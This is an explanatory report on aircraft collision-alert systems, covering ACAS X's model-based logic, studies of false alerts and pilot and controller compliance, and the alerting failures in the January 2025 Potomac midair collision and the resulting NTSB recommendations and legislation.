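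The same update, version 7.1, replaced the confusing phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old phrase meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but a study of French airspace found 15 cases in 2004 and 2005 in which they did the opposite.

### How ACAS X calculates whether to alert

Each correction of this kind added another rule to the logic. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes a system that engineers had built by hand over many years, with some rules that nobody could justify any longer. The laboratory had helped develop TCAS, and it began developing a replacement, with FAA funding, that would derive its rules from a model of the problem.

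ACAS X models an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain results. The state consists of the time to a possible collision, the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft and any advisory already in force. At each step, the system can stay silent or issue an advisory. A model gives the probability of each possible next state, and the designers assign a very large penalty to a near-collision, a small one to an advisory, and extra penalties to reversing an advisory or demanding a faster climb or descent.

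The best choice in each state is the one with the lowest expected total cost:

J(s) = lowest value, over all actions a, of [c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

Here J(s) is the expected cost from state s onwards, c is the immediate cost of the action, and p is the probability of moving to a later state s′. The sum weights each future cost by its probability.

Dynamic programming solves this by working backwards. It starts at the moment of closest approach, where the penalties are already known, very large for a collision and zero for a safe pass. The computer uses them to find the action with the lowest penalty one step earlier, then uses those results for the step before that, until it has covered the whole encounter. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, for a problem that may need as many as 10 million states. The resulting table was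 about 300 megabytes.

An example with invented penalties shows how the method compares alerting now with waiting. A collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory has a penalty of 50. Another aircraft is approaching at nearly the same height but is still some distance away. An advisory now would leave a 0.1 per cent chance of collision, for an expected penalty of 50 + 10 = 60. If the system waits a few seconds, there is a 90 per cent chance that the aircraft will drift apart and need no advisory. Otherwise it gives one later, with a 0.3 per cent chance of collision and an expected penalty of 50 + 30 = 80. Since there is only a 10 per cent chance of needing the later advisory, the expected penalty of waiting is 8. Alerting at once would have the lower expected penalty if that chance were above 75 per cent.

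Kochenderfer and colleagues found that, in a simplified version of the table, the best action when two level aircraft were at almost the same height was sometimes to wait and see which ended up higher. Waiting avoided some needless alerts and some advisories in the wrong direction. This result surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years, because the older logic has no such delay.

### Uncertain positions and uncertain pilots

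In flight, ACAS X calculates a range of possible positions and speeds for the other aircraft, each with a probability, and uses those probabilities to weight the costs in the table. It then adds costs that depend on the current situation, such as those that suppress advisories near the ground, and chooses the action with the lowest total. The system does not learn in flight, and the same inputs always produce the same output.

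The pilot is another source of uncertainty. If the model assumes that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, the table gives no alert in the last five seconds because it would come too late to help, even though a real pilot might react faster and escape. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warned that safety can suffer when pilots don't respond as assumed, and extended the method to cover uncertain responses. The model behind ACAS X assigns some probability to a wide range of delays.

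### How ACAS X compares with TCAS II

Kochenderfer and colleagues tested TCAS and ACAS X on simulated encounters and on recorded US radar tracks. ACAS X had a 47 per cent lower risk of collision than TCAS and gave 40 per cent fewer alerts. The risk of a near-collision was 9.0 per cent of the risk with no system for TCAS, and 4.8 per cent for ACAS X. (The paper also calls this a 54 per cent improvement, but 54 per cent is the share of the TCAS risk that remained.) For aircraft passing 500 feet apart in height, alerts fell by 56 per cent. But on parallel approaches, ACAS X gave over a third more alerts than TCAS, because the model behind the table did not include these approaches. A variant called ACAS Xo now addresses them.

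A later European test found a smaller safety gain when all pilots complied. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared ACAS Xa, the airliner version, with TCAS II version 7.1, using simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa's safety benefit was 16 to 24 per cent greater than TCAS II's when all pilots followed their advisories and about 47 per cent greater when one pilot did not. ACAS Xa also gave about 60 per cent fewer resolution advisories.

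Some of that reduction came from close encounters in which ACAS Xa gave no alert. It gave a resolution advisory in 85 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 97 per cent for TCAS II. The cases without an alert all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety from them. The report still recommended that training material warn pilots about these cases, because a crew used to TCAS II might expect an alert. TCAS II performed slightly better than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system.

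In both studies, ACAS X can be safer with far fewer alerts, which a higher threshold alone could not achieve. The size of the gain is less certain because both studies rely on simulation, and the European encounter model was adapted from one from Lincoln Laboratory, where ACAS X was developed. The European model is still a useful check on the US results because it draws on more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data. However, its traffic is from 2015, 2016 and a single day in 2018, and service data would be needed to show how real crews respond.

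ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, accepted ACAS X in 2022 as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1, and European regulators approved the airliner version in March 2025. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and manufacturers had not confirmed when equipment would be available. At least 25,000 aircraft carried TCAS II at that time. That many aircraft could hardly have switched to ACAS X by late 2026, so most airline crews still hear alerts from TCAS II.

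### Who sets the price of a nuisance alert?

Both systems balance needless alerts against the risk of collision. In TCAS II, that balance is implicit in thresholds such as 25 seconds and 600 feet. ACAS X uses an explicit penalty for each advisory, which engineers can change before recalculating the table. In the invented example, a collision carries the same penalty as 200 advisories. If the penalty for an advisory doubled, the system would wait longer and alert less often, which would increase the risk of collision.

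Engineers set these penalties by repeated tuning rather than by measuring the harm that nuisance alerts do. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe how experts from several organisations reviewed simulation results and set targets, such as fewer reversals. Engineers then adjusted the logic and reran the simulations, over six rounds. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes the aim as performance that is safe, suitable and acceptable. The final penalties therefore reflect a judgement about how many alerts pilots and controllers should have to tolerate. European evaluators applied their own acceptability criteria, drawn up in 2015.

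This makes the trade-off easier to inspect, but the result still depends on how the model represents pilots. The European tests used a standard pilot, who responds as international guidance expects, and one who does not respond at all. The ACAS X table allows for varied reaction times, but it does not track how many nuisance alerts a pilot has already heard. The twentieth nuisance alert therefore carries the same penalty as the first, and the modeled pilot responds to the next real alert as well as if there had been no nuisance alerts.

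Designers could account for alert fatigue by increasing the penalty for issuing an advisory, but they would need to know how much the fatigue weakens pilots' responses.

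## Do frequent false alerts make pilots and controllers respond less?

In laboratory experiments, frequent false alerts often make people respond more slowly or less often, but the effect is sometimes small. A study of live air traffic control found no such effect. Airline pilots often fail to follow TCAS II advisories correctly, but most pilots probably hear too few advisories for repetition to be the reason.

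### Experiments on false alerts

The name "cry-wolf effect" comes from a 1983 book on false alarms by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that people tend to match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. If three-quarters of the alarms are true, people respond to about three-quarters of them.

Matching, or responding to the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell a true alarm from a false one. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, responding to all of them is right 75 per cent of the time, while responding to a random three-quarters is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 for the true alarms plus 0.25 × 0.25 for the false ones). Matching would be worse in flight, where most alerts are false. If 1 alert in 100 were true and a crew responded to a random 1 in 100, they would ignore nearly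 every real hazard. But pilots and controllers can usually check an alert against a display or the view outside, so they can do better than matching.

Wickens and Colcombe cite Dixon and Wickens's 2006 experiment on simulated drone control as further evidence that false alerts reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. The evidence is less clear on which kind of error does more harm. False alerts seemed worse in the gauge-monitoring experiment by Dixon and colleagues, but Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments suggest that misses are worse.

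Two experiments each tested 12 student pilots. As a stand-in for flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, while a traffic display in the corner of the screen showed a new aircraft every ten seconds. They had to click on any aircraft that would pass within three nautical miles. An alerting system, which used either a red border or a voice saying "conflict conflict", classified 75 per cent of the aircraft correctly. One experiment set the alert threshold to produce equal numbers of misses and false alerts, and the other used a lower threshold.

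| | Balanced threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, out of 80 aircraft | 10 | 4 |
| False alerts, out of 80 aircraft | 10 | 16 |
| Share of alerts that were true | 78% | About 70% |
| Sensitivity (d′) of the alert alone | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| Sensitivity (d′) of pilots using the alert | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Tracking error (lower is better) | 274 | 245 |

With the lower alert threshold, pilots detected conflicts much more accurately and tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe attribute the better tracking to pilots' reliance on the alert, which missed fewer conflicts and so let them spend less time watching the traffic display.

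The lower threshold had mixed effects on compliance. According to the paper's abstract, compliance decreased, but average response times did not differ significantly between the lower and balanced thresholds. Pilots responded about a second more slowly with the lower threshold when tracking was easy, and also when the alert had three levels instead of two. With the ordinary two-level alert, they responded to correct alerts faster at the lower threshold, so by that measure their compliance rose.

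Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the gain in accuracy. They suggest that slower responses gave conflicts more time to develop, which made the conflicts easier to judge. The alert itself can have contributed little, because Meyer and Kuchar's approximation for a person and an aid working together implies that a pilot with an aid this weak could reach a sensitivity (d′) of 3.38 only if the pilot's sensitivity without the aid was already about 3.2. Each threshold also had a different group of pilots, so some of the gain may reflect differences between the groups.

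These experiments were also a mild test of the cry-wolf effect, because about 70 per cent of the alerts were true even at the lower threshold. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the effect could be stronger in systems where most alerts are false.

The three-level alert added an amber border, or a voice saying "traffic traffic", for aircraft that would pass at three or four miles and were therefore hard to classify. In theory, this would let pilots keep tracking when the threat was doubtful and switch quickly when it was clear. The third level gave no overall benefit. With three levels instead of two, pilots tracked worse at the balanced threshold, and at the lower threshold they detected conflicts less accurately when the tracking task was hard.

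In a 2007 review of experiments on imperfect aids, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid that is less than about 70 per cent reliable is worse than no aid. People tend to keep depending on such an aid even when they would do better to ignore it, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect.

Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, including those where it correctly gives no alert. The conflict detector in the earlier base-rate example is 99 per cent reliable, even though only 1 in 100 of its alerts is true. A warning system can therefore produce mostly false alerts and still be above the 70 per cent limit.

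### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

FAA managers asked for a study of how controllers use alerts after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded to them properly. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared alert records with voice recordings from 22 US facilities. It covered 607 conflict alerts and 178 alerts about aircraft flying too low.

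Controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of the conflict alerts at en route centres, which handle cruising traffic, and 44 per cent at terminal facilities, which handle traffic around airports. They did not respond to 91 per cent of the low-altitude alerts at en route centres and 61 per cent at terminal facilities.

Many of these alerts probably needed no response. At en route centres, 52 per cent of the aircraft in conflict alerts were special-status flights, such as military flights in airspace reserved for them or training flights that had agreed their manoeuvres with controllers beforehand. Nearly a third of the alerts at these centres also ended within 12 seconds, before any instruction could have taken effect.

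Controllers responded to conflicts involving 394 aircraft, and for 67 per cent of those aircraft they responded before the alert began. When a controller's first response was an instruction to change course or height, given after the alert, it typically came about 88 seconds later. Controllers evidently saw few of these situations as urgent.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of the conflict alerts were nuisance alerts. A year later, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gave lower estimates of 62 per cent for en route centres and 44 per cent for terminal facilities. These estimates match the shares of alerts that drew no response.

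Both estimates count an alert as a nuisance if the controller did nothing and no error followed, so they cannot distinguish a controller who checked the alert and judged it harmless from one who had stopped paying attention because of alert fatigue and was lucky. The 2007 report also describes a clearer case of people rejecting an alert. After an accident, investigators found that someone at an air traffic facility had muted the loudspeaker for low-altitude alerts with paper and masking tape.

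Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested this more directly in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They used radar tracks from five facilities to determine, for each of 497 conflict alerts, whether the alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long that took and whether the aircraft got too close to each other.

Overall, 47 per cent of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found no link between how common false alerts were at a facility and missed or late responses to true ones, although the cry-wolf effect predicts more of these where false alerts are more common. They found no link with losses of separation either. As in the FAA study, controllers often acted before the alert.

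This is the best evidence against a cry-wolf effect among controllers, but a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a modest effect. The facilities also differed in their controllers and traffic, which could hide such an effect.

False-alert rates can be much higher elsewhere. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, or about one a day. Experts judged 313 of them to be false. Controllers who work with that system may respond quite differently from those at facilities where about half the alerts are true.

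### Do pilots follow TCAS II advisories?

Compliance is easier to measure for pilots because a resolution advisory calls for a specific manoeuvre. Even so, early estimates of the share of advisories that pilots did not follow ranged from 1 to 35 per cent, according to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*. That uncertainty led to a survey of pilots, which drew 3,800 responses from 90 countries and covered the five years to 2017.

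Radar data measure compliance more directly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, analysed 1,176 advisories issued over 12 months in busy western and central European airspace. Under a strict test of compliance, only 38 per cent of aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds, and 55 per cent after twelve.

The strict test is hard to meet at eight seconds, because a pilot who takes the standard five seconds to react has only three left to change the aircraft's vertical speed. An adjusted test also counts pilots who had not yet reached the target vertical speed but were changing speed quickly enough. By that test, about 55 per cent followed the advisory at eight seconds and 54 per cent at twelve. A further 31 per cent were responding in the right direction at eight seconds, but too weakly.

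Results under the adjusted test varied with the type of advisory.

| Advisory | Followed at 8 seconds | Too weak | No response | Opposite or excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 30% | 41% | 24% | 5% |
| Descend | 34% | 35% | 23% | 8% |
| Level off from a descent | 69% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| Level off from a climb | 62% | 32% | 2% | 4% |

Pilots responded worst to advisories to climb or descend. Of 38 aircraft in level flight that received one, 24 showed no response after eight seconds. In one encounter, the pilot responded too weakly to a climb advisory, and the two aircraft passed within 24 feet vertically and less than a nautical mile horizontally. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to comply.

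In a US study, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2017) used a much looser test and still found that many pilots did not respond. They examined 80,955 encounters that began with an advisory to climb or descend, and counted a response if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Pilots responded in 56 per cent of all encounters, and in 62 per cent excluding approaches to parallel runways.

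A pass-or-fail count can make compliance look worse than it is. In tests reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs. But on average they complied for 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration, so many of the failures must have been brief.

Newer data are limited. *SIRM Insights* (2025), from the airlines' trade association IATA, uses flight data from April 2022 to March 2024, but few airlines took part. IATA planned to add the adjusted test to its shared data dashboard in 2025.

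Alert fatigue from repeated advisories is unlikely to explain the European results. The radar data contained 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or roughly one every 7,200 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every nine years. The count leaves out very short advisories, so the true rate is somewhat higher, but it is still too low for pilots to become used to them.

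Pilots may distrust advisories for other reasons, such as colleagues' stories or the more frequent traffic advisories. They may also handle an advisory badly because it is so rare. None of these studies recorded how many nuisance advisories each pilot had already heard, so the designers of ACAS X cannot use them to estimate how much each nuisance advisory weakens a pilot's next response.

### Skilled filtering or alert fatigue?

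Operators who ignore an alert may have information that the alerting system lacks. If they use it well, they should ignore alerts mainly when the situation is safe.

The US data partly fit this explanation. Londner and Moss found that two circumstances most strongly influenced whether pilots responded. The response rate was 45 per cent on approaches to parallel runways and 29 per cent for advisories that reversed the aircraft's vertical direction.

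When both applied, pilots responded only 7 per cent of the time. Nearly all of those advisories called for a descending aircraft to climb, and complying would usually have meant abandoning the landing. Crews on parallel approaches often have the other aircraft in sight, and TCAS II is known for needless alerts there, so many of the decisions not to respond were probably reasonable.

Other results suggest that pilots do not filter advisories very accurately. In the European data, compliance was no better at high altitude, where other aircraft are harder to spot. It should have been better there if pilots ignored advisories mainly because they could see the traffic. Above 29,000 feet, pilots had followed only 4 of 28 climb advisories by the strict test at eight seconds.

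Londner and Moss also simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters. In one version, every pilot had the same average chance of responding to a climb or descend advisory. In another, the chance varied with the situation, as in the radar data. Collision risk was higher in the second version because pilots were less likely to respond in the kinds of encounter where responding helped most. The simulation did not include whether crews could see the other aircraft, so it may underestimate their judgement.

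The case for filtering is stronger for controllers because their radar display shows a conflict developing before the alert begins. The recordings show that they often act on the display.

How operators respond to alerts may also depend on whether they understand why the alerts occur. A conflict alert for two military aircraft in formation is a nuisance, but the controller knows what caused it and has no reason to doubt an alert about two airliners. A false alert is more likely to damage trust when a radar error has shown an aircraft that does not exist.

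False alerts in experiments are often random errors with no visible cause, whereas many of the needless alerts in the FAA study had causes that controllers would recognise. This difference may explain why the cry-wolf effect appears in laboratories but not in control centres. None of these studies tested this explanation by comparing the two kinds of alert directly.

Nuisance alerts can do harm even when operators understand them. In a survey of 50 commercial pilots by Peryer, Noyes and colleagues (2005), *Auditory Alert Characteristics*, 46 per cent said an auditory alert had impaired their performance when they were busy. One wrote that important visual warnings "become invisible" when they compete with loud nuisance traffic alerts.

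Pilots may also turn off some alerts. According to Michalski and Drozdowski, some crews on parallel approaches briefly switch TCAS II to a mode that gives only traffic advisories, to avoid unwanted resolution advisories. A crew that forgets to switch back will get no resolution advisories in the next conflict. Over 14 days, 696 of 122,068 airline flights spent at least five minutes in this mode above 10,000 feet. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these cases were crew mistakes, although some were probably equipment faults.

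The field studies are also too small to rule out rare but disastrous failures to respond. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the FAA study's wider sample led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get closer than the rules allow, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 error in 500 alerts. The study by Wickens and colleagues included only about 260 true alerts, so if controllers ignored 1 true alert in 500, the sample would more likely than not include no ignored alerts.

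People usually discover failures this rare only after an accident, as with the tower's alerts before the January 2025 collision near Washington. An investigation can show in detail how people responded to one alert, but not how often controllers respond correctly to similar alerts when no accident follows.

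## What did the alerts do before the January 2025 Washington collision?

On the night of 29 January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Alerts sounded in the control tower and in the airliner during the last half-minute, but the airliner's pilots did not see the helicopter until about a second before impact.

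The airliner was PSA Airlines Flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet arriving from Kansas. The helicopter was a Black Hawk on a flight to test its pilot's skills with night-vision goggles. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives several causes. One was a helicopter route that the FAA had placed close to a runway's approach path. Another was heavy use of visual separation, in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it. The report lists the limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft as a contributing factor.

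### The last two minutes

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the airliner. They report it in sight, and he approves visual separation. |
| 30 | The airliner is turning left towards runway 33 at about 500 feet. |
| 26 | A conflict alert begins in the tower. |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew if they can see the airliner. In the airliner, a voice says "Traffic, traffic". |
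| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner. |
| 15 | The helicopter's instructor pilot again reports an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation. |
| 7 | The conflict alert stops. |
| 1 | The airliner's crew pull the nose up sharply. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 278 feet, as the conflict alert starts again. |

The helicopter crew missed two pieces of information. In his first call, the controller described the airliner as "circling" to runway 33, a path that would take it across the helicopter's route. The word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's recording, and radio reception on board was poor. The airliner was then 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five aircraft approaching in the dark. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had reported it in sight without positively identifying it. Later, one of the helicopter's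 pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the instruction to pass behind the airliner.

### Was the controller suffering from alert fatigue?

Conditions in the tower could produce alert fatigue. Controllers told investigators that conflict alerts were common. They often received alerts for aircraft on diverging paths, and an alert could continue after they had dealt with the conflict. In the 30 minutes before the collision, the alert tone is audible behind 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. Some of those transmissions caught the same alert, but radar replays of the last 18 minutes show five separate activations, or one every three or four minutes.

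The controller called the helicopter only about six seconds after the alert began. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that controllers whose first instruction came after an alert typically took 88 seconds to give it. But the controller may have been acting on what he saw on the radar display or out of the window, in which case the six seconds do not measure his response to the alert.

The controller's words give more reason to suspect alert fatigue. FAA rules make a safety alert a first priority once a controller recognises that two aircraft are dangerously close. The prescribed call begins "Traffic alert", then gives the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, a manoeuvre to fly "immediately". The controller instead asked a question, gave a routine instruction and then approved visual separation again. By the time the instructor had answered, 11 of the 26 seconds had passed.

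Workload could also explain this. One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airliners, and the NTSB found that his high workload contributed to the lack of safety alerts to either crew. The helicopter crew had also told him that they could see the airliner. If they could see it and were keeping clear of it, the conflict alert was a nuisance alert.

The alert gave the controller little help in judging the danger. Its software uses three methods to detect a conflict, some of which project the aircraft's paths forward while others use only their current positions. The controller hears the same tone and sees the same flashing "CA" beside each aircraft whichever method detects the conflict. Even a controller who trusted every alert would have needed other information to judge how serious this one was.

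The recordings are therefore consistent with alert fatigue but do not establish it. To separate fatigue from workload, researchers would need to compare how controllers handling the same amount of traffic respond to similar conflicts after many needless alerts and after few.

### "Traffic, traffic" in the airliner

TCAS II gave the airliner's crew a traffic advisory when the helicopter was about a nautical mile away. The spoken alert gave no direction, so the pilots had to look down at a display to learn where to search. TCAS II cannot measure direction precisely enough to work out which way another aircraft is heading, so the symbol for that aircraft has no arrow. The display may have shown only the helicopter's distance and height as text, without its position, which happens when only the antenna under the airliner receives the other aircraft's transponder signal. The flight recorder does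 not store which kind of advisory appeared.

Neither of the airliner's pilots mentioned the advisory aloud. At almost the same moment, they could hear the controller's question to the helicopter, with the tower's conflict alert in the background. They could not hear the helicopter crew's replies, because helicopters used a different frequency.

The pilots were also in the most demanding part of the approach, a low turn at night in gusty wind. Investigators had two PSA crews fly it in a simulator. The crews received a traffic advisory at about the same point as the accident crew and were told to search outside for five seconds. One captain looked ahead and saw only the river. The other found his aircraft was too high as he began to search, and abandoned the landing. Both pilots in his crew rated the workload at 7 out of 10, which the scale classes as intolerable. Two crews are too few to show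 how often this would happen, but they knew the advisory was coming, and the simulated air was calmer than on the night of the accident.

PSA's manual gave the standard instruction to look for the traffic but not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The crew got no resolution advisory because the airliner was at 448 feet, and TCAS II suppresses resolution advisories below 900 feet in descent. If the airliner had been 50 feet lower, the system would also have suppressed the voice alert for the traffic advisory.

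The 900-foot limit is meant to prevent nuisance alerts, but it may be out of date. When engineers set it, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off were triggering resolution advisories in aircraft about to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to filter out many of those alerts, but the limit has not changed.

Investigators asked five PSA pilots about the height at which resolution advisories stop, and only one answered correctly. A pilot who doesn't know the limit may assume that traffic is not a serious threat because there is no resolution advisory. The NTSB concluded that without a resolution advisory, the accident crew were unaware of how severe the conflict was.

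### The tablets in the helicopter

The helicopter had no built-in traffic alerting. Its crew carried two tablets with a navigation app, which used a portable receiver to show nearby aircraft on a map. The NTSB calculated that the app could have given an alert 48 seconds before impact, placing the airliner straight ahead, two miles away and 500 feet above.

The crew probably never noticed any such alert. Army pilots usually strapped the tablets to a thigh and did not watch them while flying low along the Washington routes, because the flying took too much attention. Their helmets could not receive the tablet's sound, and the helicopter was too loud for them to hear it directly. The app was designed to silence its voice alerts below 250 feet, and the helicopter was only nine feet above that.

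### Would other equipment have prevented the collision?

Most aircraft in busy US airspace must broadcast their position, speed and height, a function called ADS-B Out. ADS-B In equipment receives those broadcasts and can show other aircraft on a display, with arrows for their direction of travel. US rules did not require it, and no certified version was available for the CRJ700. The NTSB simulated what the airliner's crew would have heard if they had had such a display with spoken alerts.

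With ADS-B In, the crew would have heard "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before impact. That is 40 seconds earlier than the TCAS II advisory, and they would have known where to look. A second alert, 35 seconds before impact, would have given the helicopter's distance as two miles. The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B data because its transponder had the wrong settings, but the display would still have shown it because ground stations also send radar positions to aircraft with ADS-B In.

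Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, has said that ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the collision, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). Her claim goes further than the simulation, which showed when the alerts would have sounded but not whether the pilots would then have spotted the helicopter. It had few visible lights, was hard to see against the city and hardly moved across their view. ADS-B In displays also give no instructions for avoiding other aircraft, and the FAA does not intend pilots to use them to keep themselves separated from other traffic. Even so, 59 seconds' warning would have given the crew time to ask the controller about the helicopter or to abandon the approach before the final turn.

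Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different collision-avoidance systems. With ACAS Xa in the airliner, the traffic advisory would have come about eight seconds earlier, but the crew would still have received no resolution advisory, because ACAS Xa currently has the same height limits as TCAS II. In further simulations, the laboratory lowered those limits and, separately, equipped the helicopter with ACAS Xr, the version for rotorcraft.

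| Airliner's system | Helicopter's system | Height limit for the airliner's resolution advisories | Reduction in near-collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | None | Lowered to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa | None | Lowered to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| TCAS II | ACAS Xr | Unchanged | More than 50% |

These figures are for near-collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The model did not include the aircraft's dimensions, so the laboratory could not count actual collisions. It ran each set-up at least 100 times with different errors in the position data. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and obeyed every resolution advisory after five seconds.

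Real pilots are less reliable, as the European radar data showed, and a crew about to land might be especially reluctant to follow an advisory. The reductions are therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The simulations also covered only this one encounter, so they cannot show how many nuisance alerts a 300-foot limit would produce in ordinary landings.

The draft design of ACAS Xr stops giving alerts below 200 feet, which was the maximum published height for helicopters on this route. The system could help in the simulation partly because the accident helicopter was flying above that limit. A crew who kept to the limit could have had no alerts. Lincoln Laboratory found that lowering the cut-off to 100 feet would significantly increase the benefit.

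### What the NTSB recommended

In a February letter, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA for conflict alerts in control towers that stand out more and reflect how severe the conflict is, followed by training for controllers. Indicating severity would help whether or not alert fatigue played a part, because controllers would no longer have to work it out themselves.

For aircraft, the letter recommends several changes:

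- Spoken traffic advisories should give the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height, and whether it is climbing or descending. Displays should show which way it is heading.
- All aircraft that must have ADS-B Out should also have ADS-B In, with alerts that the crew can hear.
- Aircraft that now have to carry TCAS should carry ACAS X, including those already in service.
- Helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports should carry ACAS Xr once its standard is published.

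The NTSB was more cautious about height limits. It asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa can safely give advisories closer to the ground, and to require the change only if it can. The study would need to cover the ordinary landings that the simulations left out.

After the accident, the FAA first acted to keep helicopters and airplanes apart. In March 2025 it removed the section of helicopter route beside the airport, which reduced the danger there without relying on anyone to respond to an alert.

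### The dispute in Congress

In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. In February 2026, the bill fell one vote short in the House of Representatives, under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in April.

The NTSB had objected to the ALERT Act before that vote. At the time, the bill required many aircraft to carry equipment "capable" of receiving ADS-B data, which is weaker than requiring crews to have the equipment working. Most aircraft without turbine engines would have needed it only near busier airports, although they share other airspace with airliners. A committee would have negotiated the details, and the FAA would have had to adopt its recommendations. The bill called for a task force and a plan to improve the tower's conflict alerts, but it did not require the improvements.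 The NTSB's investigators believed the ADS-B section would seriously harm their efforts to get ADS-B In adopted, which the agency had sought since 2008.

On 7 December 2026, leaders of the House and Senate committees announced a compromise. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that aircraft already required to have ADS-B Out would need working ADS-B In by the end of 2031. Larger aircraft would need a system built into the cockpit. *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (IANS, 2026) says some operators could get up to two more years to install the built-in system, and some special and experimental aircraft would be exempt.

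The deal would also narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position. Routine and proficiency flights would no longer qualify, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). A flight like the Black Hawk's would probably then have to broadcast. But ADS-B Out on the helicopter would not by itself have given the airliner's crew or the controller better information, because the airliner had no receiver and the tower already had the helicopter on radar.

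The compromise is weaker than the NTSB's recommendations on ACAS X. Walsh reports that it directs the FAA to develop a plan for advancing the technology, whereas the NTSB wanted the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft.

Congress had not passed the compromise by 8 December, when IANS reported on it, though its sponsors expected to include it in a year-end package. If it becomes law, the FAA will have a year to propose the ADS-B In rule. Until a rule takes effect, US airliners can fly without ADS-B In, and an airliner with TCAS II on the same approach would get no resolution advisory below 900 feet.

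## Why do crews miss or mishandle alerts that do sound?

The airliner's crew in the Potomac accident never mentioned the traffic advisory they received, and many other accidents have followed alerts that worked as designed. Pilots can fail to notice a loud alarm when a difficult task takes all their attention. If they do notice it, surprise or too many other alerts can lead them to respond incorrectly.

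### Where the response breaks down

Mumaw analysed 46 airline accidents and serious incidents from 1998 to 2014 and found an alerting failure in 42 of them. Mumaw classified each failure by the step in the crew's response where it occurred. Some events involved two hazards, so the table counts 54 failures.

| Hazard | No alert | Not noticed | Not understood | Wrong action | Poorly carried out | Total |
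|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall or near-stall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Terrain | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Low airspeed | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Steep bank | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Other | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| All | 17 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 54 |

In 17 cases the crew got no alert, often because the aircraft was an older design with no alert for that hazard. In the other 37, an alert came on but did not lead to a recovery.

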